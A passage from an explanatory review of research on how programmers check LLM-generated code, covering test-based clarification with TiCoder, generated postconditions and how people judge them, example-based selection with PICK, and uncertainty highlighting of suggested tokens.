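The gap was smaller for tables (93.8% against 86.7%) than for JSON, a format for nested data (77.8% against 54.1%). Two other sets of tasks involved editing or searching for images, where some errors came from overlooking objects in a photo. The average therefore isn't a good estimate for ordinary functions. Still, errors can accumulate quickly when each answer permanently removes candidates. If errors were independent, someone who answers 64.1% of questions correctly would get four in a row right only 17% of the time, compared with 61% for someone who answers 88.5% correctly.

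Judging a proposed output is usually less work than producing one, but people may accept a wrong output that looks right. In the missing-number task, the proposed output happened to be right, and Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might not have noticed the error if TiCoder had proposed 3. In the underscore task, both proposed outputs were wrong and everyone rejected them. One was easy to reject because the test required the function to accept "Hello_world", which plainly breaks the rule about lowercase letters. Fakhoury and colleagues report no case in which the tool proposed a wrong output as tempting as 3. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) examines the related question of whether people can judge general statements about a function's output.

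Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question they are unsure about. A tool could also keep discarded suggestions available, or warn the programmer when an answer removes nearly all of the suggestions. Their experiment tested none of these safeguards.

### Which part of the aid helped

TiCoder shortened the list, gave people ready-made tests and clarified the request. The experiment can't separate these effects, but some of its details help narrow down the explanation.

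Someone choosing at random would be right one time in five with the full list and one time in three with three suggestions left. Easier guessing would therefore account for an improvement of at most 13 percentage points, compared with the 44 points reported for people who judged outputs. People don't choose at random, though, and a shorter list could also have helped by giving them more time to examine each suggestion or by removing the most tempting errors. In the underscore task, however, the three people who failed without tests each chose a different suggestion, so no single one seems to have misled everyone.

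The ready-made tests probably helped people begin. Of those three, one ran nothing, and the other two wrote tests that did not expose the error. In the product task, two people without tests checked only the suggestions that looked promising and chose wrong ones. Participants could not make the final choice from TiCoder's tests alone, because every suggestion still on the list was consistent with their answers, but they could change the input and reuse the test.

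More direct evidence suggests that the tests clarified the request. People without tests had trouble understanding the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence" in the product task. One of them could explain the question only after making up an example with the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 1. The interviewer answered questions but avoided giving concrete examples, so as not to influence participants. In the TiCoder conditions, the tests were concrete examples. Part of the gain may therefore have come from a better explanation of the task, which programmers would need less if they had written the request themselves.

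A larger experiment could give one group the tests with all five suggestions, a second group the shortened list without the tests, and a third group worked examples in the task description. If the examples alone helped as much as TiCoder, it would be unnecessary to ask users about tests or discard suggestions in tasks like these.

The researchers also selected problems for which the model could write reasonable tests, and chose tests that would remove one or two faulty suggestions. The result therefore shows the value of two questions already known to be useful. In real use, some questions would remove nothing and others would remove far more. The list also always contained a correct suggestion. In Bigram, where all five suggestions were wrong, a procedure like this could at best leave an empty list, and the experiment did not test how people would respond to that.

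### Simulated users and newer models

To test TiCoder on hundreds of benchmark problems, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the programmer with a program that took its answers from the reference solution. This simulated user never makes mistakes, so the results are an upper limit. With GPT-4-32k on one benchmark, the top suggestion was correct 67.1% of the time without questions, 81.6% after the simulated user judged one proposed output, and 84.8% after it answered one question by supplying the correct output.

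Fakhoury and colleagues report an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five questions with supplied outputs, but the individual results in their paper average 33.5 points. The gains ranged from 16 points for GPT-4-turbo to 54 for an older model that was initially right much less often. TiCoder can only choose among existing suggestions, so it helps less when most of them are correct.

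Better models still need clarification. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined about 200 bugs from each of two recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They classified 82–83% of them as errors that a person could recognize from an English description of the code. Incomplete requests were the largest source of these errors, at 44–47%. Typically, the model made a plausible choice that the user didn't ask for, such as returning a default value instead of reporting an error. TiCoder's questions could expose such choices if the code suggestions differ on them.

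Yuan and colleagues also compared TiCoder with three other ways of involving users, on code from the newer GPT-5.4. One was their own tool, which translates code into structured English and highlights lines that may not match the request. Eight people, half of them with little programming experience, did eight tasks each. They rated TiCoder as more laborious than the English descriptions. This is weak evidence about which approach is better, because there were only 16 attempts per tool and the researchers were evaluating their own tool.

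Their more general objection is harder to dismiss. Approved tests, like live values, can miss errors on inputs the programmer hasn't checked, and the outputs of data analysis programs are often hard to judge from examples. For example, few people could tell whether a proposed figure for an investment strategy's average return over ten years is right without calculating it themselves.

### Passing checks that nobody approved

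Coding agents often run tests on their own and return code that has already passed. *ZORO* requires the agent to point to the relevant code and supply unit tests for each of the developer's rules before continuing. In 36 coding sessions, agents followed 80% of the rules with the tool and 51% without it. The accompanying study of 12 users was qualitative and did not measure whether they accepted the right code.

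A passing result can mislead people when they don't know what the tests cover. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each build six Python functions with a coding agent. The interface showed whether the code passed a set of hidden checks, and participants needed a pass to move on. For each person, the agent's first version was correct on two tasks, wrong and failing the checks on two, and wrong but passing on two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

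When faulty code passed the checks, participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants readily noticed failures that the checks exposed, but in those cases a comment also explained the problem.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked further after the pass, for example by reading the code, running it or asking the agent to check it, but many of these checks could not have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should return to zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those cases they did not realize what it meant.

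Unlike TiCoder's users, participants never saw or approved the individual inputs and outputs in these checks. A list of what the checks covered might have made the missing refund easier to notice. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that future tools highlight untested requirements, but they did not try this. Their study also had no condition without checks, so it can't show whether the passing result made people less careful or whether they would have missed just as many defects without it.

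Results also varied widely by task. The billing defect was fixed by 75% of participants, but the one in the hardest task by only 8%. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice or feedback may have helped. Participants were about as likely as before to do some extra checking, and their confidence barely changed, but more of them recognized the defect.

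## Whether programmers can judge generated assertions

If a tool showed programmers the checks a suggestion has passed, they could read a few lines instead of a whole program. This helps only if they can tell correct checks from incorrect ones. Most people who judged proposed outputs in the TiCoder experiment could do this, but each test covered a single input. Other tools generate general statements about what a function returns, which cover many more cases but are harder to judge.

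An *assertion* is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a condition is false. A *postcondition* is an assertion about a function's result that must hold for every valid input. For the Bigram function, a postcondition might require that no pair of letters in the string occurs more often than the returned pair. Unlike a test, this postcondition can check the result for any string without anyone having to work out the right answer first.

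In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had language models write postconditions from English descriptions of functions. One use they envision is for programmers to approve a few postconditions, which then constrain the code a model suggests. Like TiCoder's tests, postconditions can also clarify an ambiguous request. For example, one description asked for duplicates to be removed from a list but didn't say whether to keep one copy. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading, so the programmer could pick the one they meant.

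Endres and colleagues score a postcondition on two qualities. It is *correct* if a right implementation satisfies it for every valid input, which they approximate with a set of test inputs. Its *completeness* is the share of wrong implementations that it catches:

completeness = wrong programs that violate the postcondition / all wrong programs tried

The wrong programs are a language model's failed attempts at the same task. The postcondition "true" is correct but has a completeness of zero. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) describes a less extreme case, a postcondition for a sorting function that only requires the output to be as long as the input. Every correct sorting function satisfies it, but so does a function that returns the list unchanged. The Bigram postcondition above is also incomplete, because for *agtagt* it accepts *gt* as well as *ag*. Both occur twice, so it would miss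 the error from the LEAP experiment.

An incorrect postcondition flags correct code as wrong, while an incomplete one misses some wrong code. Using GPT-4, Endres and colleagues obtained a correct postcondition for up to 96% of the problems in a Python benchmark, and the correct postconditions caught up to 81% of the wrong programs on average. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), which evaluates newer models such as GPT-5, also scores correctness and completeness separately.

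### Two postconditions for one function

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali et al., 2026) tested whether people can tell correct postconditions from incorrect ones. Endres, a co-author, also helped propose the approach whose underlying assumption the study tested.

One of the functions in the experiment takes two lists and returns the elements they have in common, sorted and without repeats. Here are two generated postconditions for it, with the variables renamed:

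```python
# Postcondition A
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result)
assert result == sorted(set(result))

# Postcondition B
assert result == sorted([x for x in a
                         if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

Postcondition A correctly requires every returned element to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted with no repeats. Postcondition B builds a list from `a` and compares the result with it. The condition `result.count(x) == 1` counts how often a number occurs in the result, where a correct function leaves only one copy, so it doesn't remove repeats as it appears to. A number that occurs twice in `a` therefore enters the new list twice. If `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but B compares this with [1, 1] and fails.

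Of the participants who saw A, 92% recognized it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw B recognized it as incorrect. This was the widest gap for any function in the study. Both percentages come from small groups, probably 12 out of 13 people for A and one out of 10 for B, since the study collected about 14 answers per postcondition.

The two postconditions accept the same results unless `a` contains a repeated number. Neither example in the function's description has a repeat in the first list, so anyone who tried B on those examples would have found nothing wrong. Both postconditions are also incomplete, because they would accept a function that always returned an empty list.

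### What 86 programmers got right

The full experiment used 26 short functions from HumanEval, a set of Python problems that OpenAI created to evaluate code generation. Each function had one correct and one incorrect postcondition, generated by older OpenAI models. The 86 participants, about two-thirds of them professional developers, judged ten items each in an online survey. Each item showed a function, its description and one postcondition, and participants had to assume that the function was correct. They decided whether the postcondition was correct, rated how completely it captured the function's behavior, and gave their confidence on a scale from 0 to 5.

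| | Correct postcondition | Incorrect postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Share judged accurately | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Mean time when judged accurately | 103.4 s | 123.0 s |
| Mean time when misjudged | 108.4 s | 97.1 s |

Participants accepted about half of the incorrect postconditions and rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. The odds of an accurate judgment were nearly three times as high for correct postconditions as for incorrect ones (p < 0.001). Average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14, whether or not the postcondition was correct and whether or not the participant judged it accurately.

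Participants could tell correct postconditions from incorrect ones to some extent, but not well, and they leaned towards accepting them. They did better than guessing, even with 49% accuracy on the incorrect ones. If they saw equal numbers of both kinds, they called about 62% of all postconditions correct. Someone who answered "correct" that often without reading anything would recognize 62% of the correct ones and 38% of the incorrect ones. Participants did about 11 percentage points better on each kind (a calculation that is not in the paper).

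People who caught an incorrect postcondition took about 26 seconds longer than people who accepted one. Some of that extra time may have gone into confirming an error they had already noticed, so the difference does not show that slowing everyone down would help.

Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to study comments and pre-registered only their hypotheses about comments. They found the unexpected gap between correct and incorrect postconditions during early analysis, so that part of the study is exploratory. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size depends on which incorrect postconditions participants saw. Each function had only one, and the researchers had removed trivial and very long ones. The pattern was reversed for a function about matching parentheses, where 82% recognized the incorrect postcondition but only 18% recognized the correct one.

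Kaufman and colleagues also conclude that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness. For correct postconditions, participants' ratings rose with the measured share of wrong programs caught, but the correlation was weak (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement), so someone relying on such ratings would often prefer the weaker of two checks. Programming experience, Python skill and practice writing assertions did not predict accuracy in judging correctness.

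### Comments raised confidence but not accuracy

Language models often explain their assertions in English, and Kaufman and colleagues expected such comments to help. They compared having no comment with four kinds of comment:

- *exact*, equivalent to the postcondition
- *over-specified*, with a requirement that the postcondition lacks
- *under-specified*, with a requirement missing
- *incorrect*, with requirements both added and missing

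For postcondition A, the under-specified comment mentioned that the elements were in both lists and sorted, but left out that they must be unique.

Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact, and they took time to read. People spent about 94 seconds on an item without a comment and 105 to 115 seconds on one with a comment. With only about 144 answers per condition, the study could easily have missed a benefit of a few percentage points.

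Under-specified comments may have hurt participants' judgment. Participants were less accurate with them than with exact comments (p = 0.037) and slightly less accurate than with no comment (54.3% versus 62.7%), though Kaufman and colleagues describe the second difference as anecdotal. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the evidence that accuracy fell is fairly weak. There is stronger evidence that under-specified comments raised confidence, which averaged 4.25 with them and 3.99 with no comment (p = 0.005).

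The JavaScript experiment by Li, Treude and Turel did not establish whether comments mislead people when the material is wrong. These results add some reason to worry, since an incomplete comment can make a programmer more confident in a judgment without improving it.

### Why wrong checks got through

To find out how people reach these judgments, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud. Each judged five postconditions, all with exact comments, and three of the five were incorrect. The researchers chose the three functions with the widest gaps in the survey and the two with the narrowest, so the items were not typical. The participants got 11 of the 50 judgments wrong.

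Participants often compared the postcondition with the function's description clause by clause, which works when the clauses correspond. For example, one function's description required integer inputs, and participants quickly noticed when the postcondition lacked that requirement. Five of the postconditions in the think-aloud study had been easy in the survey, with an accuracy of at least 75%. For four of these, every participant who saw them compared clauses.

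Postcondition B shows how this method can fail. The description requires elements that are sorted, common to both lists and unique. B contains a call to `sorted`, a check on each list and a condition that looks like a test for uniqueness. Each phrase in the description seems to match part of B, so a reader finds the error only by working out what the last condition counts.

An example that breaks the postcondition would show that it is wrong, but participants seldom started with one. In 18 of the 29 cases where they thought a postcondition was incorrect, they worked through a counterexample, and in 14 of those 18 they used it to confirm a doubt they already had. Someone who has matched B's clauses has no doubt to confirm, and so no reason to try a list with a repeated number. Participants occasionally tried to break a postcondition they thought was right.

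Participants made 11 errors in total, seven of them in the 12 cases where they relied partly on intuition. This does not prove that intuition caused those errors, because people may fall back on it when an item is too hard to judge any other way.

### Would running the assertion reveal the error?

A serious limitation of the survey is that it did not run any code, whereas an assertion in real use runs with the program. Each incorrect postcondition by definition failed on at least one correct output, so running the program could expose the error. The experiment therefore can't show how many incorrect postconditions would go unnoticed in practice.

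However, running an assertion reveals an error only if the input triggers it. Postcondition B would pass on both examples in the function's description and fail later, perhaps long after the programmer had approved it. An incomplete postcondition always passes on correct code, so running it there doesn't show that it is incomplete.

When an assertion fails, someone has to decide whether the assertion or the code is wrong. Yuan and colleagues' tool asks users to approve statements about the program in English, then searches for inputs that violate them. It sends any violation back to the language model, which tries to repair the code. If a user had approved B, the model would have tried to repair a function that was already right.

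Like a generated test, an assertion can pass because it contains the same mistake as the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) presents a tool designed to address this problem. The tool first prompts a model to state what should hold according to the written requirement alone, before giving it the code. A second model can then accept a specification that the code violates, since the code itself may be wrong.

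In *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, Honfi and Micskei (2017) asked 54 graduate students to classify 15 generated tests each as correct or wrong. The tests were for a Bitcoin library or a mathematics library, both written in C#, and the researchers had planted three faults in each library. The test generator, like EvoSuite, took its expected outputs from the code, so a test could encode a fault. Students could run the tests and step through the code in a debugger, but the median student still accepted 33% of the tests that encoded a fault and rejected 25% of the correct ones. Only two students classified all 15 correctly.

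All of these tests passed. Running them could show what the code did, but the students still had to know what it should do. One correct test recorded that a function returned infinity for an input of 171. Students often misjudged it, probably because they expected an error. A postcondition written from an English description can fail on faulty code, so running it would give more information than the students had. No experiment described here tests how well programmers judge such postconditions when they can run them.

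### Other notations and other ways of asking

Similar problems appear outside Python. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether rules written in a formal logic would guarantee that a robot team won a game of capture the flag. Participants chose the right answer from three options 45% of the time. They tended to accept both valid rules and rules that allowed the team to lose. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no detectable difference.

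Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and none had tested this with participants. In some later work, participants rate specifications, which leaves open whether they can judge them correctly. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students rated how well generated specifications captured what a program was for, and gave them about the same scores as the reference specifications. The generated ones may have been as good, or the students may not have been able to see a difference in quality.

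Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, had people judge examples instead of formulas. Their tool, PICK, works much like TiCoder, but on notations such as *regular expressions*, which are patterns for matching text. Users see strings that some candidate expressions match and others don't, and say whether each string should match. PICK removes a candidate only after two contrary answers, so one mistake cannot eliminate the correct candidate. In pilot rounds where one contrary answer was enough, many more people ended up with no candidates.

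In the main experiment, 50 people chose a regular expression by reading the candidates, and two groups of 50 used PICK, one with the candidates visible and one without.

| Share who reached the right outcome | Reading | PICK, candidates visible | PICK, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of *a* and *b* with *b* in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
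| Calendar dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The differences between reading and PICK were significant for the first and third problems in both PICK groups, and for times only when the candidates were hidden. On the first problem, 19 of the 50 readers chose an expression that wrongly excluded every string with an odd number of letters. None of the 13 readers who regularly used regular expressions got both the first and third problems right.

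The dates problem tested whether people notice when every candidate is wrong, a question the TiCoder experiment left open. The result is encouraging, but eliminating every candidate counted as success, and people can also do that by answering inconsistently. In a second experiment, with rules about who may access files and systems, a right candidate was always available, yet people using PICK were two to four times as likely as readers to eliminate them all. PICK users still chose the right rules more often overall (60–70% against 40–46%), though not every difference was significant. Prasad and colleagues argue that ending up with nothing is safer than accepting a subtly wrong rule, because the user then knows that something has gone wrong.

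A similar tool for assertions could show the programmer the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] and ask whether the answer should be [1] or [1, 1]. Few people would choose [1, 1]. But PICK relies on notations in which a computer can always find an example that distinguishes two candidates. This isn't possible for Python programs in general, so a tool for Python would have to search for an example and would sometimes find none.

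Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Viverra*, generated C programs with assertions, discarded the assertions that automatic verifiers could not confirm, and turned the rest into English comments. Crowdworkers then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the programs, with at least 20 people per version of each question. Accuracy was higher with the comments on eight of the ten questions. On a question about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%.

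That experiment measured how well people understood the code, and the comments had an advantage because the researchers based each question on a fact stated in one of the comments. The guarantee is also limited because the verifiers examined a reduced version of each program in which loops ran at most five times, so a verified statement could still be false of the original. A statement can also be true of a program that does the wrong thing. For the faulty Bigram suggestion, a verified comment could accurately describe how the code breaks ties, but the programmer would still have to notice that they wanted a different order. Wu and colleagues warn that a partial set of verified facts may lead users to believe that the whole program is correct.

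## Highlighting where the model was uncertain

Highlighting shows programmers which parts of a suggestion to read first, whereas runtime values, tests and assertions give them something extra to read. The tool colors the tokens that seem most likely to be wrong, much as a spell checker underlines doubtful words. (A *token* is a small unit of text or code, and a language model produces one at a time.) Whether this helps depends mostly on how the tool chooses which tokens to color.

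The method that needs the least computation uses probabilities the model has already calculated. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next and then picks one. The *generation probability* of a token is the probability the model assigned to it at that step. A tool can color every token whose generation probability is below some threshold.

A low generation probability doesn't necessarily mean an error. Suppose a model is naming a variable that holds a running sum, and assigns 35% to `total`, 30% to `result` and 15% to `amount`. All three names would work, but a tool that colors everything below 50% would mark whichever one the model picked. The same thing happens wherever code has several correct continuations.

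A high probability does not mean that the code is right. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) shows two programs that the model CodeLlama wrote for the same task, which required comparing every pair of elements in a list. One program does this. The other fails because it compares only neighboring elements, yet its tokens had about the same average probability. Each token was a likely continuation of the code before it, even though the program as a whole was wrong.

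In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) proposed basing the highlights on a different quantity, the probability that a programmer will have to change or delete a token to get working code. The code model doesn't supply this probability, so a separate *edit model* has to estimate it from what programmers did with similar suggestions.

### One faulty character

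One of the tasks in their experiment, Base 7, was to convert an integer to a string of base-7 digits. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, suggested a function that was nearly right but put an extra 0 in its output. This made-up version has a similar error:

```python
def base7(num):
    if num == 0:
        return "0"
    if num < 0:
        return "-" + base7(-num)
    else:
        return base7(num // 7) + str(num % 7)
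```

The function calls itself on smaller numbers until it reaches zero, where it adds an extra "0". For 10, it returns "013" instead of "13".

In Codex's version, highlights based on generation probability fell on correct words such as `class`, `if`, `else` and `return`. The edit model marked only the faulty "0". Keywords like `if` often have low probabilities because they come at points where several kinds of statement might work. In the other tasks, the probability-based highlights also fell on comparison operators, new variable names and a comment.

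With the "0" deleted, the function passed all the tests participants had, but it then failed an edge case the tests didn't cover. In the made-up version, that case is zero, for which the repaired function returns an empty string. No highlight could mark this second problem, because the problem is missing code.

### Thirty programmers, three conditions

The 30 participants worked for a large US technology company and had used Python before, but 16 had never used an AI completion tool. They did three tasks from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming problems, and received one predetermined suggestion from Codex for each. The suggestion for Base 7 needed one deletion to pass the tests. The one for Most Common Word, which finds the most frequent permitted word in a text, needed two small repairs. The one for Ugly Number, which checks whether a number has any prime factors other than 2,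 3 and 5, used the right method but was written in what looks like Ruby rather than Python.

To build the edit model, Vasconcelos and colleagues first asked nine other employees to correct the same suggestions, six per task. A token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed, deleted or commented out any part of it. The tool highlighted tokens that at least four of the six had edited, which came to 203 characters across the three tasks. For the comparison, the researchers set the threshold for generation probability at 0.694, which highlighted a similar total, 205 characters. The highlights were in different places, with most of the edit model's in Ugly Number, the suggestion that needed the most repair.

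In a within-subjects design, each participant did one task with no highlights, one with generation-probability highlights and one with edit-model highlights, in random order. They had ten minutes per task and could run the tests whenever they liked. The researchers registered nine hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose their main outcomes after seeing the results.

| Mean | No highlights | Generation probability | Edit model |
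|---|---|---|---|
| Time, capped at 10 minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Suggested tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 79.8% | 75.3% |
| Workload (0–100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Participants were 58 seconds faster with edit-model highlights than with generation-probability highlights (p = 0.003). They were 40 seconds faster with edit-model highlights than with no highlights, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.066). Generation-probability highlights had no detectable effect on time compared with no highlights (p = 0.511).

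The differences in tests passed (p = 0.145), workload (p = 0.228) and the overall share of tokens left unchanged (p = 0.164) were not significant. But participants added significantly fewer characters with the edit model than with no highlights (p = 0.010), and they also made fewer keystrokes in an exploratory count (209.5 against 280.1). Someone who wrongly believes the code is finished also types less, but participants didn't pass fewer tests with the edit model, so they were probably repairing the code more directly.

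The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the edit model chose better places to highlight than generation probability did. It gives weaker evidence that the edit model's highlights save time compared with no highlights, and it did not establish any gain in accuracy.

### What the ten-minute limit hides

Seventy percent of participants ran out of time both with no highlights and with generation-probability highlights, compared with 44% using the edit model. The reported averages imply that those who finished took about 7.6 minutes without highlights and 7.5 minutes with the edit model. Nearly all of the edit model's time advantage over no highlights therefore comes from more people finishing, about 17 of 30 against 9 of 30. A simple comparison of those counts gives p = 0.07, but it ignores that the same people took part in both conditions. The paper reports neither the finishing times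 nor this p-value.

The accuracy figures mostly reflect whether people finished in time. In Base 7 and Most Common Word, everyone who finished in time passed all the tests, whichever highlights they had. Low scores in these tasks came from people still working when time ran out.

The results for Ugly Number were different. People who finished it in time without highlights passed all the tests, but finishers passed an average of only 33% of the tests with generation-probability highlights and 50% with edit-model highlights. Highlights may have led some people to submit too early. But only 8 to 11 people did this task in each condition, and many ran out of time, so these averages could depend on two or three people.

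Even with more time, the study would not have tested how people decide whether to accept suggestions, because participants had tests that could show them something was wrong. The highlights could mainly help them find what to change. Every suggestion was faulty, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment, so we can't tell from the results whether highlights make people distrust good code. Generation-probability highlights are likely to have that effect because they often mark correct tokens.

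The highlights may also have helped partly because the study used a bare editor. One participant liked the edit model's highlights because they pointed to compilation errors that the editor did not explain well. Ordinary Python editors underline many such errors without any AI, including most of the Ruby syntax in Ugly Number. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants were also faster on average in the other two tasks with the edit model's highlights than without highlights.

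### Whether the color changed what people edited

The edit model marked tokens that programmers were likely to change anyway, so a high rate of edits to those tokens doesn't prove the highlights had an effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore looked at how often programmers edited the same tokens when they weren't highlighted.

| Share of these tokens that participants edited | Without highlights | With highlights |
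|---|---|---|
| Tokens the edit model marks | 46.5% | 64.7% |
| Tokens with low generation probability | 23.2% | 26.1% |

Highlighting the tokens chosen by the edit model raised the share of them that participants edited by about 18 percentage points, while highlighting tokens with low generation probability raised it by only about three. Participants seem to have looked at the highlighted code and edited it only when they saw a plausible reason to. One participant ignored the generation-probability highlights completely and said they were so frequent that they became noise.

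These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that poorly chosen highlights mainly waste programmers' attention. If a tool often highlights correct code, its users could also learn to ignore the occasional useful highlight. A single session with three tasks is too short to test this.

### An edit model that had seen the answers

Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their edit model is close to a best case. It was based on how six people had corrected these exact suggestions, using the same tests. A tool for everyday work would have to predict edits to code that nobody has seen before. The researchers propose training such a model on companies' existing records of how users change AI suggestions, but they did not build one.

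Even with this advantage, the edit model predicted edits only roughly. It marked a token only if at least two-thirds of the first group had edited it, yet participants without highlights edited only 46.5% of the marked tokens. The researchers attribute the gap to the small number of people whose edits the model was based on, and perhaps to the time limit.

Records of edits are also imperfect training data because programmers change code for reasons of taste, such as a preferred variable name, and leave errors in place when they don't notice them. If no one notices an error, its edit probability is zero, and a tool trained on these records will leave it uncolored, even though programmers most need to be told about such errors.

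### Code without a highlight

A second objection is that people may treat unmarked code as safe. Several participants said in interviews that they took a lack of highlights to mean the code was correct. The missing edge case in Base 7 is a small test of this. Three of the nine people with edit-model highlights submitted code with that error, as did three of the ten with generation-probability highlights and two of the eleven with none. The rates are similar, but the three with edit-model highlights submitted sooner, after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 9.05 minutes for the three with generation-probability highlights and 7.53 for the two with none. With so few people in each group, this difference could easily be chance.

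The token data show no sign that highlights made participants neglect unmarked code. Participants left 87.1% of unmarked tokens unchanged when they had edit-model highlights, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when they had none. Vasconcelos and colleagues report this difference as significant, but the 79.3% includes the tokens that most needed editing. The published averages imply that, excluding those tokens, people without highlights also left about 87% unchanged (a calculation not in the paper). The highlights seem to have added edits in the marked places without reducing edits elsewhere. This is only mildly reassuring, because counting edits to existing tokens can't show whether people overlooked missing code.

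In the interviews, participants also reacted to sketches of other designs. They wanted highlights narrow enough to point to a problem and few enough not to distract. Most rejected exact percentages. Many disliked a single score for the whole suggestion because they would still have to find the error. Several wanted the tool to explain why it had marked something, or to let them adjust its sensitivity. They had little use for a list of alternative tokens, which they could type faster themselves, but thought alternatives for a whole line or block might help. *HiLDe* (2025) combines uncertainty highlights with local alternatives.

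### Does uncertainty locate errors in newer models?

Codex is an old model, and the probabilities of later models could better indicate where they make errors. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing uncertain tokens with known errors, without involving programmers.

The most favorable evidence comes from He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDec*. They used *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

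*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of a token, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has a probability of 1, and it rises as more tokens become plausible. He et al. found 46 points where wrong programs from DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B first departed from a correct solution, such as a `return` where a loop should have begun. Median entropy was 1.26 at those points and 0.03 at the other 2,889 tokens.

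Because errors are rare, even a signal that looks this good could produce mostly false marks. A tool that colored every token with entropy above 1.26 would mark half of the 46 points. If 5% of the other tokens also exceeded that level, it would mark 144 of them too, or about six false marks for every real one. The 5% is an assumption, but in a related test on correct solutions, the share above 1.2 was below 10% for most models. The tool would also mark tokens in programs that contain no errors.

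He et al. used entropy to guide the model instead of the programmer. When entropy is high, their system pauses, explores how the code might continue after each of several likely tokens, and keeps the most promising one. It paused at an average of 6.75% of tokens and raised the share of problems solved by up to 20.9 percentage points. A false alarm uses a little computing time in this system, but a false highlight takes up a programmer's attention, so a signal can be accurate enough to guide the model and still too noisy for highlighting.

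Gros and Devanbu tested more directly whether low probability shows where an error is in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025). They collected programs written by GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and had stronger models repair the faulty ones with as few changes as possible. They counted a token as faulty if the smallest successful repair changed it. They then measured how often a randomly chosen correct token received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen faulty one, which would happen 50% of the time with random scores.

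| Source of the confidence score | GPT-4o, all problems | Qwen, all problems | GPT-4o, real projects | Qwen, real projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | 61% | 52% | 58% | 50% |
| Agreement with five new samples | 73% | 74% | 73% | 73% |
| Model's own rating of each line | 72% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| Trained classifier | 76% | 79% | 58% | 54% |

Generation probability was little better than guessing, and for Qwen on functions from real software projects it was no better. The second method has the model write the program five more times and scores each token by the share of versions that keep it, so a token kept in three of the five gets a confidence score of 60%. The method worked about equally well on functions from real projects and on the full set of problems.

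The classifier in the last row learns to predict which tokens a repair will change, using a language model's internal state as the model processes the code. It is similar to the general edit model that Vasconcelos and colleagues hoped for, but its training data come from repairs that pass hidden tests, so they can include errors that human programmers would have missed. It did best when trained on problems like those in the test. For the real-project columns, it had trained only on other kinds of problems, and most of its advantage disappeared.

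A similar problem appears in diffusion language models, which revise many tokens in parallel instead of writing them in order. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) planted errors in programs and tested whether three such models were least confident in the faulty tokens. They rarely were, and for one model, Dream-7B, the least confident token was a planted error only 9.4% of the time.

### Confidence in the program as a whole

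Uncertainty might still show that a program contains an error, even if it can't show where. Rathnasuriya and Yang examined this in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models' average token probability was 0.88 or higher for both correct and incorrect programs. Averaging can hide a few low-probability tokens, so the researchers also looked at the tenth of each program's tokens with the lowest probabilities. On short, self-contained functions, these probabilities were usually slightly lower when the program was wrong.

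On BigCodeBench, a harder set of tasks that rely on software libraries, the pattern reversed for two of the models. In CodeLlama's programs, the least confident tenth had an average probability of 0.73 when the program was wrong and 0.60 when it was right. A tool with a fixed threshold would probably have colored more of the correct programs than of the wrong ones. CodeLlama solved only 6.5% of these tasks, so the figure for correct programs comes from just 75 programs, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

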